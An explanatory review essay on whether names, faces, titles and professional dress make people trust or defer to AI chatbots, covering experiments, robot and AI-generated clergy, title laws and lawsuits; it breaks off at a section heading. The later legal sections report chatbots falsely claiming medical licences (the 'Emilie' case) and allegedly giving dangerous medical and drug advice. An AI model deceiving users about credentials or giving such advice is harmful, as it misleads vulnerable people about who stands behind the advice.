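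On a rating scale, 75 per cent also described the chatbot as conscious. But when the researchers asked people to say in their own words what had felt human or not, fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness. About 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24 per cent how well the chatbot understood their perspective and 22.5 per cent its speed. These percentages are rough because a language model sorted the answers into categories, and even two human raters often disagreed on them. Still, most of what people noticed was in the text and its timing, which a new picture would not change.

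Humanlike ratings also varied by country, averaging 3.98 on a five-point scale across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Some of that gap may arise because people in some countries give high survey ratings more readily.

#### Changing the design and the manner separately

In a second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues randomly assigned 2,400 people to four versions of the chatbot. The United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil each had 400 participants.

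The humanlike design was named Alex, or a local equivalent, and had a human emoji. It wrote informally, used emojis and varied the length and speed of its replies. The machine-like design had a robot emoji and a neutral, steady delivery. Separately, the researchers varied how sociable the chatbot was. The sociable version was warm, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the other version kept to facts and the task. The table shows how much each combination raised the humanlike rating on the five-point scale.

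| Design | Manner | Rise in humanlike rating |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-like | Factual | Baseline |
| Humanlike | Factual | 0.204 |
| Machine-like | Sociable | 0.181 |
| Humanlike | Sociable | 0.386 |

The effect of a human name and informal style plus the effect of warmth almost exactly equals their combined effect, so neither made the other more effective. All the changes together also had a smaller effect than the country group, which made a difference of 0.69 in the first study.

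Participants did not find the more humanlike chatbot significantly more competent or intelligent. This result does not support the mind explanation, which holds that people trust humanlike machines more because they see them as more competent or intelligent.

#### Trust and engagement

The humanlike versions did not significantly raise the trust that people reported across the whole sample. The researchers also had participants play a game for money. Each player received 100 points and could send any number, *x*, to the AI. The researchers tripled that amount, and the AI decided how many points, *y*, to return. The player finished with

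$$100 - x + y$$

points. Sending more is profitable only if the AI returns more than it was sent, so the researchers used *x* as a measure of trust.

Players sent almost exactly as much to the most humanlike version as to the least humanlike one (*d* = 0.002). A further test ruled out a difference of *d* = 0.2 or larger in either direction. This is stronger evidence than an ordinary non-significant result, which might only mean the sample was too small.

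The researchers also told players that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points. That warning may have outweighed any effect of a friendly name, and banks don't usually give customers such a warning. A conversation about food is also a poor basis for deciding whether to trust someone with money. The game therefore doesn't rule out an effect on trust in financial or medical advice, as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues acknowledge.

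People did send more messages to the most humanlike version than to the least humanlike one (*d* = 0.25). The chatbot also wrote more, although nobody had told it to, and each side may have encouraged the other to keep talking.

#### Brazil and Japan

Some countries differed from the average. In Brazil, humanlike versions increased people's stated trust, their wish to use the AI again and their sense that it could be a friend. In Japan, the humanlike design with a factual manner lowered all three. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users, who are familiar with humanlike machines, may be quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic, but they did not test this explanation.

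Each version had only about 100 users per country, so the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more. The researchers also compared three versions with the baseline on six outcomes in six countries, for a total of 108 comparisons. If the design had no effect anywhere, about five of those would still be significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The Brazilian results are harder to dismiss because several are in the same direction, but they come from the same people, and someone who enjoys a conversation is likely to give higher ratings for everything.

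*Bridging the trust gap*, a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones), found that humanlikeness affects trust in chatbots more in Eastern cultures and less in individualistic ones. The fall in Japan is the opposite of what one would expect from that pattern. Since neither source gives a dependable rule, an operator with customers in several countries would have to test a persona in each.

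### Separating the name, the picture and the style

The name "Alex" came with other features, including informal writing and variable timing. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) varied such features separately, in a setting much closer to the hypothetical bank's. In the study, 1,256 people, mostly Americans, asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had eight versions, each combining a name ("David" or "bot#156"), a picture (a photograph of a human or an image of a computer), and a humanlike or machine-like style of communication.

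Changing the name had no visible effect on how human the adviser seemed. A human photograph had a small, borderline effect, and style had the largest effect. The version with a human name and photograph but a machine-like style scored slightly lower than the fully machine-like version, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The bank's photograph of a smiling woman might likewise do little to humanize a chatbot that writes in a machine-like style.

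None of the changes significantly affected cognitive trust, the belief that an adviser is competent and reliable, or affective trust, the feeling that it is warm and means well.

In the same data, however, people who found the adviser more human also trusted it more. Perceived humanness correlated at 0.39 with cognitive trust and 0.59 with affective trust. Researchers who look only at such correlations could easily conclude that a human name and face would increase trust.

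A rough calculation shows how both results can be true. Suppose a cue affects trust only by making the adviser seem more human, and the whole correlation reflects that influence. The expected effect on trust is then

$$d_{\text{trust}} \approx d_{\text{human}} \times r$$

where *d*<sub>human</sub> is the cue's effect on perceived humanness and *r* is the correlation between perceived humanness and trust. With 0.59 for *r*, the results of Reani and colleagues imply the following.

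| Cue | Rise in perceived humanness (seven-point scale) | Same rise as *d* | Implied effect on affective trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanlike style | 0.290 | 0.177 | 0.10 |
| Human photograph | 0.204 | 0.127 | 0.07 |
| Human name | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.003 |

The null result for style suggests that style has little effect on trust, and that a name's effect through perceived humanness is close to zero. It doesn't rule out a small effect of style, because an experiment with about 628 people on each side of a comparison would miss an effect of 0.10 more than half the time.

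These figures are probably too high, since part of the correlation may have other causes. Someone who already trusts an adviser may describe it as more human, and a cheerful participant may give high ratings on every question. Reani and colleagues treat perceived humanness as a cause of trust, but they randomized only which design people saw, so their data can't establish the direction of causation.

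#### A picture that users make themselves

Brandt and Wang tested pictures for a companion chatbot with 162 American participants, who talked to it for ten minutes. Some saw no picture, some chose a ready-made cartoon animal, and some described an animal, such as "a wise old owl wearing reading glasses", which an image model then drew.

Trust did not differ significantly between people who made their own picture for the chatbot, people who chose a ready-made one, and people who saw no picture. Rapport, the sense of getting on well with the chatbot, averaged 3.96 out of 5 for those who made a picture and 3.53 for those who chose one, but neither group differed significantly from those who saw no picture. The experiment therefore offers some support for letting users make a picture instead of choosing one, but little for adding a picture at all.

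Brandt and Wang chose a sample size to detect medium effects, so they could have missed a small effect on trust. The pictures were also of animals, which might affect people differently than a human face would.

However, people with ready-made animal pictures were more likely than expected to talk about the AI system itself, which is slight evidence that a picture can change what users type.

The researchers also had half the chatbots continually adapt their writing style to the user's. Participants were less satisfied with these chatbots than with those whose style stayed the same, and rated them *less* adaptive. Brandt and Wang think the shifting style made the character seem incoherent. If they are right, an operator that wants a likeable persona should first make sure its writing style is consistent.

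### A robo-adviser named Charles

A robo-adviser is a program that gives automated investment advice. *The Effect of Humanizing Robo-Advisors on Investor Judgments* (Hodge, Mendoza and Sinha, 2021) tested whether naming a robo-adviser makes people more likely to follow its recommendation. In the first experiment, 108 students received advice from either a human or a robo-adviser, with or without a name, according to the newsletter article *Don't name your robo-adviser*. The named robo-adviser was called Charles.

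People were more likely to follow a human adviser who had a name, but less likely to follow a robo-adviser that had one. This is evidence against the idea that people simply apply the same social rules to machines as to humans.

In a second experiment, people relied more on a robo-adviser with a name when they thought its task was fairly simple, but less when they thought the task was complex. The newsletter's example of a simple task is deciding whether to rebalance a portfolio, or restore its planned mix of investments. For the hypothetical bank, this pattern would make the name "Emma" an advantage when customers ask about overdraft fees and a disadvantage when they ask how to invest for retirement.

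The reason is less clear. In a 2018 working paper with the same title, people found the robo-adviser more credible when it had fewer human features, and this difference in credibility statistically explained the pattern. Perhaps people want a machine to be impersonal when the calculation is hard. The newsletter's author guesses that a humanised robo-adviser "simply feels like a cheat".

In the working paper, after people learned that the recommendation had done worse than other investments, their reliance on later advice fell most for the less humanlike robo-adviser and the more humanlike human, the two advisers they had been most willing to follow at first. A name might therefore make people react less strongly to a machine's mistakes. But reliance also had further to fall where it started high, so the smaller fall for the more humanlike robo-adviser may have little to do with forgiveness.

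#### Male and female names

The effect of "Charles" may also depend on it being a man's name. Whitecotton, Samuels and Jordan compared robo-advisers with male names, female names and no name. Compared with no name, a male name made people use the advice less and a female name made them use it more. The researchers attribute the difference to gender stereotypes.

If this result holds up, Hodge and colleagues may have measured the effect of a male name in the first experiment, rather than the effect of names in general. But gender alone would not explain why the effect reversed between simple and complex tasks. Names also suggest age, nationality and social class, so a convincing test of gender would need several male and several female names that are otherwise similar.

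Both studies measured whether people would use advice, which is closer to reliance than to stated trust. Reani and colleagues found no effect of the name "David" on stated trust in a financial chatbot. These findings are compatible if a name can change what people do with a recommendation without changing how they rate the adviser. However, the robo-adviser studies are also older, and their participants had not spent years using chatbots.

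### Labels without a face

An operator can also change what people think of an AI by describing it differently. *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness* (Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 310 people and a mental health chatbot. Before the conversation, the researchers told one group that the chatbot cared about its users, another that it had no motives, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot built on GPT-3, an early large language model, and half to a version of ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules.

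People were told that a chatbot was caring, neutral or malicious, but these descriptions had no connection with how the chatbots worked. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* reports that 88 per cent of those told it was caring believed it, compared with 79 per cent of those told it was neutral and only 44 per cent of those told it was malicious. People who expected a caring chatbot also rated its mental health advice more highly.

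People who believed the AI was caring also wrote to it more positively, its replies became more positive, and the difference between groups grew as the conversations went on. The description could therefore affect what the model wrote even though the model never received it. The descriptions had larger effects with GPT-3 than with ELIZA. One likely reason is that GPT-3 could pick up the user's tone, though people may also have found it easier to believe that the more fluent program had motives.

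Telling users that a chatbot will try to deceive them is a much stronger label than giving it a first name. Nadella (2024), in *An Agent by Any Other Name*, tested something closer to an ordinary persona. Participants read a description that presented a mental wellness chatbot either as a character named Avery, Charlie or Jamie, or as a neutral "Wellness-Bot". They had more positive experiences with the characters than with the neutral version. This is a bachelor's thesis, and the characters came with descriptions as well as names, so it is weak evidence for the effect of a name alone.

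#### Human or machine

The label "human" may have the strongest effect. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, ran two studies in which 492 people had text conversations modelled on a well-known procedure for making strangers feel close. In emotionally engaging conversations, AI partners created more closeness than human partners, but only when the AI partners were labelled as human.

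The result is about closeness rather than trust, but it helps explain why names have such small effects. Participants in the studies by Schimmelpfennig and colleagues knew they were talking to an AI. The name "Alex" could make the AI seem friendlier, but it could not make participants see it as human. Presenting an AI as human is a much larger change than naming it, and an honest operator can't do that.

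### Why the results conflict

Earlier summaries of the research reported more positive results for humanlike design. *Talking body* describes a meta-analysis of 78 studies, with about 6,000 participants, in which humanlike features had a medium-sized positive effect on trust in robots. It also describes a meta-analysis of 108 samples, with about 11,000 participants, that covered robots, chatbots and other AI services and also found a positive effect on trust.

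Some of the difference comes from the strength of the cue. The name "David" is one word above a chat window. Iris had a voice as well as a name, and a robot can also have a face, a body and movement. An average that includes robots therefore probably overstates how much an operator can increase trust by renaming a text chatbot.

Small samples also make the evidence look stronger than it is. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, reports that the studies it covers on humanlike features had an average of 197 participants. Several experiments among them found no effect on trust, or an effect only under certain conditions. In one, a mismatch between an agent's voice and appearance made no difference to trusting behaviour.

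Suppose an experiment divides 197 people into two equal groups. The difference between them has to be about

$$1.96\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{98.5}} \approx 0.28$$

standard deviations to be statistically significant. If the real effect is 0.10, as in the calculation for style, every experiment that finds a significant increase will overstate it almost threefold or more. If journals then publish significant results more readily than null ones, which is known as publication bias, a meta-analysis will average the exaggerated results. Adding more small studies would not fix this. The cross-country experiment, with about 600 people per version, is less vulnerable to the problem, although an upload error meant that its researchers did not formally register their analysis plan in advance as they had intended.

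#### Different kinds of trust

Mao and colleagues surveyed 270 Reddit users about three kinds of trust in an AI assistant that appeared beside a post: whether it seemed able, whether it had integrity (kept to acceptable principles), and whether it was benevolent (had the user's interests in mind). After accounting for how intelligent people thought the assistant was, they found that those who saw it as more humanlike also saw it as more benevolent. Humanlikeness had no reliable link with perceived ability or integrity.

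A human name might therefore make a bank's chatbot seem kinder without making its calculations seem more reliable. A survey that averaged all three kinds of trust would then show a small increase, while one that measured only trust in accuracy would show none. But the evidence on integrity is mixed. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* describes a study of long-term users in which people who saw their virtual assistant as more humanlike reported more trust in its integrity. Both findings are correlations, so neither shows what would happen if an operator changed the name.

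#### Different combinations, tasks and users

A cue's effect can depend on what accompanies it. In *Texting with Human-like Conversational Agents*, nonverbal cues made a chatbot seem less humanlike when used alone, but more humanlike when it also had verbal cues or a human identity. The task and people's general tendency to see things as human also mattered. So although the effects of cues simply added up in the cross-country study, they don't always do so.

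The same systematic review also mentions that a warm manner produced more trust than a competent one in humanlike chatbots, while the reverse was true in machine-like ones. An operator that removes a chatbot's human face and renames it from "Emma" to "Account Helper" may therefore need to rethink its tone as well.

In the experiment by Reani and colleagues, perceived humanness was less strongly linked to trust among people who said they knew more about finance. These people may have judged the recommendation itself, while others relied mainly on the adviser's manner. If so, a name could have the most influence on the customers least able to check the advice, though this finding, too, is only a correlation.

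#### Promising more than the system delivers

Most of these experiments measured trust after one short meeting. A name can make an impression in that time, but people may need longer to become disappointed with the machine. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* cites a review of research on virtual agents, in which humanlike features could lead people to expect more than the system could do. Trust in such agents tended to start high and then decline.

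*Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* argues that useful communication does more than a humanlike appearance to match people's trust to what a machine can do. The bank's chatbot may earn more justified trust by telling a customer that it cannot see their pension than by having a better photograph.

A new name that raises expectations could also increase trust at first and reduce it later. In an invented example, customers rate Dr. Emma at 4.2 out of 5 after their first conversation and 3.4 after a month of unhelpful answers, while the same assistant named Account Helper would have started at 3.8 and stayed there. Dr. Emma would score higher in a survey on launch day but lower a month later. A ten-minute experiment could not distinguish this pattern from a lasting increase in trust.

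## Do titles and professional dress make people defer to an AI?

People often defer to a human in uniform. In street experiments that the psychologist Leonard Bickman published in 1974, pedestrians in Brooklyn carried out odd requests, such as picking up a paper bag, more often for a man in a guard's uniform than for a man in ordinary clothes. In surveys, patients also tend to prefer photographs of doctors in white coats to those of doctors in casual clothes.

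It is less clear that people defer more to an AI shown in the same clothes. A white coat is fairly good evidence that a person spent years at medical school, whereas an avatar wears one only because a designer chose it. Users who think about this have reason to ignore the coat, but those who respond to it out of habit may still defer.

A direct test would give people the same chatbot and advice, with "Dr." in front of its name for half of them. The chatbot experiments in the previous section tested first names and characters without credentials, so they don't measure how much a title or professional dress would increase deference. More relevant evidence comes from religion, where researchers have put machines into a role that depends heavily on authority.

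### Robot preachers

In 2019 Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, introduced a preaching robot called Mindar. It looks like the Buddhist deity of mercy and delivers a 25-minute sermon with audiovisual effects, turning its head and torso as it speaks. Mindar is a good test of whether a sacred appearance and a famous temple are enough to give a machine a preacher's authority.

In *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment*, Jackson, Yam and colleagues compared the robot preacher Mindar with a human preacher at the same temple. They surveyed visitors leaving the two preachers' buildings, paid each 1,000 yen (about $8) and let them give any part of it to the temple. At a Taoist temple in Singapore, they then had a robot and a human deliver the same sermon on different, randomly chosen days. Finally, they showed a written sermon to religious people recruited online as Christians,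 telling half that a preacher had written it and half that an AI program had.

| Study | People | Credibility of the preacher or author | Religious commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | 398 | Human 3.51, robot 3.12 (out of 5) | 80% donated after the human, 68% after the robot |
| Singapore | 239 | Robot 1.15 points lower (out of 5) | Donations about 27% lower after the robot |
| Online | 274 | Human 7.55, AI 4.40 (out of 10) | Human 6.41, AI 5.41 (out of 10) |

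The Kyoto result is the weakest of the three because visitors chose which preacher to see. Only 39 per cent of Mindar's audience believed in God, compared with 62 per cent of the human preacher's audience, and the two sermons were different. The gap in donations remained after the researchers adjusted for religious beliefs and earlier donations, but there may have been other differences they didn't measure. The credibility gap was medium-sized (*d* = 0.45).

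The Singapore experiment avoided both problems, but everyone who came on a given day met the same preacher. Because the study lasted two weeks, it compared at most about 14 days. The researchers analysed the 239 visitors as if each had been assigned a preacher separately, which makes the results look more certain than they are. A few unusually generous days could explain some of the difference in donations, but they are a less plausible explanation for a gap of more than a point in credibility.

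Visitors to the Singapore temple also rated the temple itself 0.80 points less credible on days when it used the robot. An institution that gives a machine a sacred role may therefore lose some of its authority, which a survey about the machine alone would not measure.

The online experiment is the closest to relabelling, since everyone read the same sermon and only the stated author changed. Based on the published averages, naming an AI as the author lowered the author's credibility by about 1.3 standard deviations, but lowered commitment, meaning what people expected to feel or do about their religion, by only about 0.4. The commitment answers were hypothetical, because the researchers asked people how they would feel if they heard the sermon at their place of worship.

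#### Why a robe may not work on a robot

Jackson and colleagues explain these results with a theory that an action is evidence of a belief when it would be foolish without that belief. Eating a strange mushroom, for example, is good evidence that someone believes it is safe, and celibacy and fasting can be evidence of religious belief. A human in a robe has usually made such sacrifices, but a robot cannot sacrifice anything.

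In the online experiment, people who attributed less of a mind to the sermon's author also found the author less credible, which fits the theory. But the researchers had not specified the exact analysis in advance. They also measured "mind" partly by asking whether the author could feel hunger and thirst, and software will score low on that question regardless of what people think of its sermons.

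The studies show that a machine in a preacher's role has less authority than a human in the same role, at least when people know that it is a machine. None of the three compared a titled machine with the same machine without the title, so they don't show what an operator would gain or lose by dropping one. Mindar, for example, might have raised more or less money as a plain loudspeaker.

Zheng, Law and colleagues (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, surveyed 695 Americans in two rounds and found that the more religious people were, the more often they asked AI chatbots for moral advice. Most of the link reflected a broader habit of seeking moral advice from many sources, and a smaller part reflected a belief that chatbots are an authority on morals. These findings are correlations, and the survey asked about chatbots in general, not about titles or dress. They are compatible with the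 temple studies, because someone can consult a chatbot more often than their neighbours do and still rate it far below a priest.

### The AI clergy of 2026

Everyone in the studies by Jackson and colleagues knew which preacher was a machine, but many followers of Yang Mun, an online monk, probably don't know that he is AI-generated. RNS, a religion news agency, describes him as an elderly monk in a saffron robe with more than 2.5 million Instagram followers. EBU Spotlight's *Yang Mun* traces the character to Google's AI. His website presents him as a teacher of traditional Eastern wisdom and sells books and a healing programme.

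Nikki Mirghafori, a Buddhist teacher and AI scientist, looked through the monk's Instagram page for RNS and couldn't find a disclosure that the monk was artificial. She found a video recommending three days of coconut water, olive oil and lime juice for back and hip pain. The robe bothered her as much as the advice. "You can't just put on a robe and start teaching," she said, because people associate monks with truthfulness and kindness.

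"Rabbi Goldman", an AI character with a long grey beard and a black hat, gained more than 1.5 million followers before the account disappeared from Meta's platforms. Its videos repeated an antisemitic stereotype about Jews and money and advertised a $9 guide to getting rich. Mois Navon, an Orthodox rabbi and engineer, objected to the deception but told RNS that he would accept an openly identified AI trained on Jewish texts.

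In both cases, the clothes reinforce viewers' false belief that the character is human. Viewers can then credit it with a lifetime of study and sacrifice that never happened. It is therefore more plausible here than with Mindar that the clothes give the character authority, but follower counts measure the videos' reach, not how many people obeyed them. Sales of the healing programme, or the number of people who tried the drink and postponed seeing a doctor, would be better evidence.

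The deception can do harm even when the advice is harmless. A therapist quoted in Columbia News Service's *Millions found comfort in a Buddhist monk but he was never real* (2026) said that Yang Mun "feels like a betrayal" and that learning the truth would make her question whether she could trust anything. The article contrasts Yang Mun with Buddharoid, a humanoid robot monk from Kyoto University, whose visitors know from the start that it is a machine. Buddharoid's developers intend it to assist clergy eventually, according to The Durango Herald.

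#### "A devotional interface"

Other makers disclose that their character is an AI but still give it the appearance of a religious figure. Jesus Interactive, which its makers announced on Google Play in November 2026, has an avatar based on images from the Shroud of Turin, a cloth that some people believe wrapped Jesus's body. Rabey (2026), in *New Jesus avatar joins AI-powered religious app boom*, reports that it speaks 94 languages with an Aramaic accent and draws its answers from the King James Bible and biblical commentaries. The company's president, Alizabeth James, who has no specialised theological training, described the avatar as "a devotional interface" that leads people to scripture and prayer, and denied that it was a theological claim.

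This is a fairly good answer to the charge of deception, since hardly anyone who downloads the app will think that Jesus is replying. But the face might still make people accept an interpretation of scripture that they would question from a plain search tool. Kushal Pereira, a pastor with a Sri Lankan ministry, told RNS that such a character can "seem real and give wrong information", and that people might believe something found nowhere in the Bible.

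Vikas Sahu, the founder of GitaGPT, offers a different defence in *Need spiritual guidance?* (Bharath, 2026). His free chatbot makes the teachings of the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture, easy to consult, and he says he would not discourage anyone from finding a human guru. Some living gurus have also launched chatbots under their own names. "Digital Deepak", for example, answers from decades of talks and writings by the self-help author Deepak Chopra. Chopra at least chose to lend it his authority, although he does not check each answer before a user reads it.

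Disclosing that a religious teacher is an AI would not satisfy every critic. Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk in New York, tested an AI trained on more than 1,000 hours of his lectures and was impressed by how accurately it reproduced his answers. But he told RNS that a guru has to have lived the teachings as well as know them. National University of Singapore's *Why Robot Monks Cannot Replace Human Faith* similarly argues that a robot can imitate suffering and hope without experiencing them. This objection applies to an AI that is openly labeled as much as to Yang Mun. Removing the religious title would address it, because the AI would no longer be presented as a religious teacher.

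Shaykh AI, a chatbot based on the teachings of a Sufi Muslim teacher in Vancouver, calls itself a "compassionate Sufi guide" but adds that it is neither human nor a spiritual authority. "Shaykh," however, is an honorific for a religious teacher. An experiment could test whether users give more weight to the honorific or to the disclaimer.

A chatbot can also take over a guru's role without a title or a robe. Bharath describes a family in Chennai, India, whose 27-year-old relative had died in a car crash. A well-known guru told the grieving mother that karma had caused the death, which her sister found cruel. The family turned to ChatGPT, which the sister liked because it was always available and did not judge them.

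### Laws against false titles

American states license doctors, nurses and therapists, and many restrict who may use those titles. California extended its restrictions to AI with *Assembly Bill No. 489* (AB 489), which became law in October 2025.

It makes the state's existing rules on health-care titles enforceable against anyone who develops or deploys an AI that uses the restricted terms. It also bans any "term, letter, or phrase" in an AI's "advertising or functionality" that implies a licensed "natural person" is providing the advice or care. The relevant professional board can go to court to stop a violation, and each use of a prohibited term counts as a separate violation.

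Suppose a clinic calls its chatbot "Nurse Emma", gives it a picture in hospital scrubs and describes it in the prompt as a nurse.

- The name uses a professional title, so it is the most obvious target of the law.
- A picture of scrubs is not a term, letter or phrase. The law does not mention images or dress, although the letters "RN" (registered nurse) on a painted badge would be a different matter.
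- If the chatbot writes "In my years on the ward, I saw this often", that sentence is part of what the product does, so "functionality" plausibly covers it.
- The advice itself is outside the law. The clinic can rename the chatbot "Health Helper", stop it from claiming a nurse's experience and leave the rest of its answers as they were.

An openly artificial "AI Doctor" is harder to judge, because it may not imply that a natural person is giving the advice but could still break an older rule about who may use the word "doctor". AB 489 covers only health professions, so it probably doesn't apply to the hypothetical bank's "Dr. Emma, a financial wellbeing adviser", and it would not apply to Father Justin.

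The Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025), who wrote the bill, argued that it would protect consumers, "particularly children and the elderly", by making clear whether they are talking to a chatbot or a member of their care team. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded no opposition in its analysis. The Medical Board of California (2025) planned to publicise the law in its newsletter and to help set up a code for tracking complaints by January 2026.

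#### Rules on the service

Other rules restrict more than titles. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. Such a ban targets a kind of service, so renaming the therapist "Wellness Companion" would not necessarily avoid it. Each ban's scope depends on how it defines therapy, and that definition has to distinguish treating depression from listening to someone who has had a bad week.

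The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) discussed a similar proposal in August, which would stop AI from independently performing clinical functions that require a licence. Such a rule would apply to any chatbot that did a clinician's work, whatever it was called.

### "Emilie", doctor of psychiatry

In May 2026, Pennsylvania sued the company behind Character.AI under the state's long-standing ban on practising medicine without a licence. Users of the platform have created more than 18 million chatbot characters. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), a state investigator searched the platform for "psychiatry" and selected a character called Emilie, whose description read, "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

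The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. According to the petition, Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment. When asked whether she could assess him for medication, she replied that it was "within my remit as a Doctor". She claimed a degree from Imperial College London, a British registration and a licence in Pennsylvania, and gave an invalid licence number.

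The description supplied only the title. The licence number first appeared in the conversation, like the invented careers in Diep's experiments, so removing the title might also make such claims less common.

Pennsylvania argues that the company practised medicine unlawfully by letting a character present itself as a licensed doctor. The law it relies on makes it illegal to "practice, or attempt to offer to practice" medicine without a licence. It also lets the state seek a court order without showing that anyone was injured.

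Emilie had taken part in about 45,500 user interactions by 17 April 2026. Some users surely treated the conversation as fiction, so that number does not show how many people believed her. If a prohibited phrase appeared once in 1 per cent of those interactions, that would amount to 455 separate violations under a law like California's AB 489.

The lawsuit did not end the practice elsewhere. *Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) reports that in June, Spotlight PA reporters prompted chatbots on five websites to claim they were licensed to practise medicine in Pennsylvania. By October, Character.AI's owner was in bankruptcy, and 40 attorneys general asked for protections in any sale of the business, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). They noted that a buyer could reverse the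 company's voluntary restrictions on minors. They were also concerned about users' private conversations with characters presented as psychologists, therapists and doctors. This suggests that a false title may also affect what people disclose.

This table compares the rules that quote or describe their own reach most clearly.

| Rule | Name or title | Look | Claims in conversation | The service itself |
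|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 489 | Yes, if it implies a health-care licence | Not mentioned | Yes, through "functionality" | No |
| Pennsylvania's medical practice law, as the state applies it | Yes, as part of posing as a doctor | Not at issue in the Emilie case | Yes, including the false licence number | Yes, if it amounts to practising medicine |
| California's proposed ban on independent clinical work by AI | Irrelevant to this ban | Irrelevant to this ban | Irrelevant to this ban | Yes |

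### The same advice without a title

Some of the most serious allegations involve ChatGPT under its own name. In July 2026 a pastor named Scott Winters sued OpenAI after a near-fatal blood clot in his lungs. According to *AI in Health Care*, a summary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, he claims that GPT-4o diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder, wrote him a "personalized recovery plan" and repeatedly assured him that his symptoms were not serious. His doctors blamed the clot on long immobility, which he says resulted from following the chatbot's advice. One of his lawyers, quoted by Tech Justice Law, said that ChatGPT had "acted like a medical authority" without a doctor's responsibility.

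The parents of Sam Nelson, who died at 19, also allege that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence, in their case by recommending doses of drugs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. CBS News reports that ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine kratom, a supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said that he had used a version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. Another suit, covered in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment.

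Winters also relies on California's new rules for AI in health care, but AB 489 seems a poor fit for his case. The summary includes no title or phrase that implied a licensed human, and the state passed the law about three months after his injury. His claim that the chatbot practised medicine may have better prospects because it does not depend on a title. A court in San Francisco has grouped the case with other suits over ChatGPT.

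#### What a title rule can achieve

The best argument for a rule against chatbots claiming false professional titles is that these claims mislead users even when the advice is good. A medical licence implies that the holder is trained, that an official can revoke the licence, and that patients have somewhere to complain. A user who believes a chatbot's claim to have one is wrong on all three points, even if the diagnosis is correct. An operator also gives up very little by removing the claim, since no patient benefits from a false licence number.

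Opponents can reply that a ban on titles wouldn't stop chatbots from giving dangerous medical advice. ArentFox Schiff cite an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, a product with no doctor's title, underestimated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of emergencies. "Emilie, doctor of psychiatry" could become "Emilie, a good listener" and continue to discuss medication. If most users already follow the advice of a chatbot without a title, as Winters says he did, banning titles will prevent few injuries.

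Title rules do have the limits the objection describes, but those limits are a weak reason to allow false titles. The objection would be stronger if title rules replaced rules about the service, but Pennsylvania's case combines the two. Lawmakers can justify a title rule as a ban on deception, but they can't calculate how many injuries it will prevent until experiments estimate how many more people follow "Dr. Emma" because of the "Dr."

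Rules that govern the service can cover a chatbot that uses no title, but they have greater drawbacks. They have to separate medical information from medical practice, and ChatGPT can move from one to the other within a single reply. A strict rule would also take correct advice away from people who have no doctor to ask. AB 489 leaves that advice available and bans only the suggestion that a licensed human wrote it.

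## Does a change in trust lead to a change in reliance or harm?

A change in trust sometimes changes what people do with an AI's advice, but a trust score doesn't measure whether they end up better or worse off. Even a good estimate of how many more people follow "Dr. Emma" because of the "Dr." wouldn't be enough to determine this, because the outcome also depends on which advice they follow.

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly. Users follow 70 per cent of its right answers and 50 per cent of its wrong ones. The operator then adds a face, and both rates rise by 10 percentage points. The last row of the table shows a different improvement, in which users learn to spot doubtful answers.

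| | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Total followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No face | 56 | 10 | 66 |
| Face | 64 | 12 | 76 |
| No face, but users spot doubtful answers | 72 | 4 | 76 |

With the face, users follow more of both the correct and the incorrect advice. The gap between the two rates is still 20 percentage points, so users are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the last row, they follow just as much advice in total but make a third as many mistakes. Average answers to the survey question "How much do you trust this assistant?" could easily be the same in both cases. Raees and Papangelis call the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference "appropriate reliance", which improves only in the last row.

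The face could still do more good than harm. If following a right answer brings a benefit *b* and following a wrong one does damage *c*, the face changes the total by

$$8b - 2c$$

which is negative only if a wrong answer does more than four times as much damage as a right one does good. The threshold of four comes from the AI's accuracy, *a*. When reliance rises by the same number of points for right and wrong answers, the change is harmful if

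$$\frac{c}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

For an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time the threshold is 19, and for one that is right half the time it is 1. The same face could therefore be harmless on a chatbot that explains overdraft fees and dangerous on one that suggests drug doses, with identical trust scores. (The calculation assumes that people who ignore a wrong answer avoid the damage, although some will make a different mistake of their own.)

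### Following wrong advice

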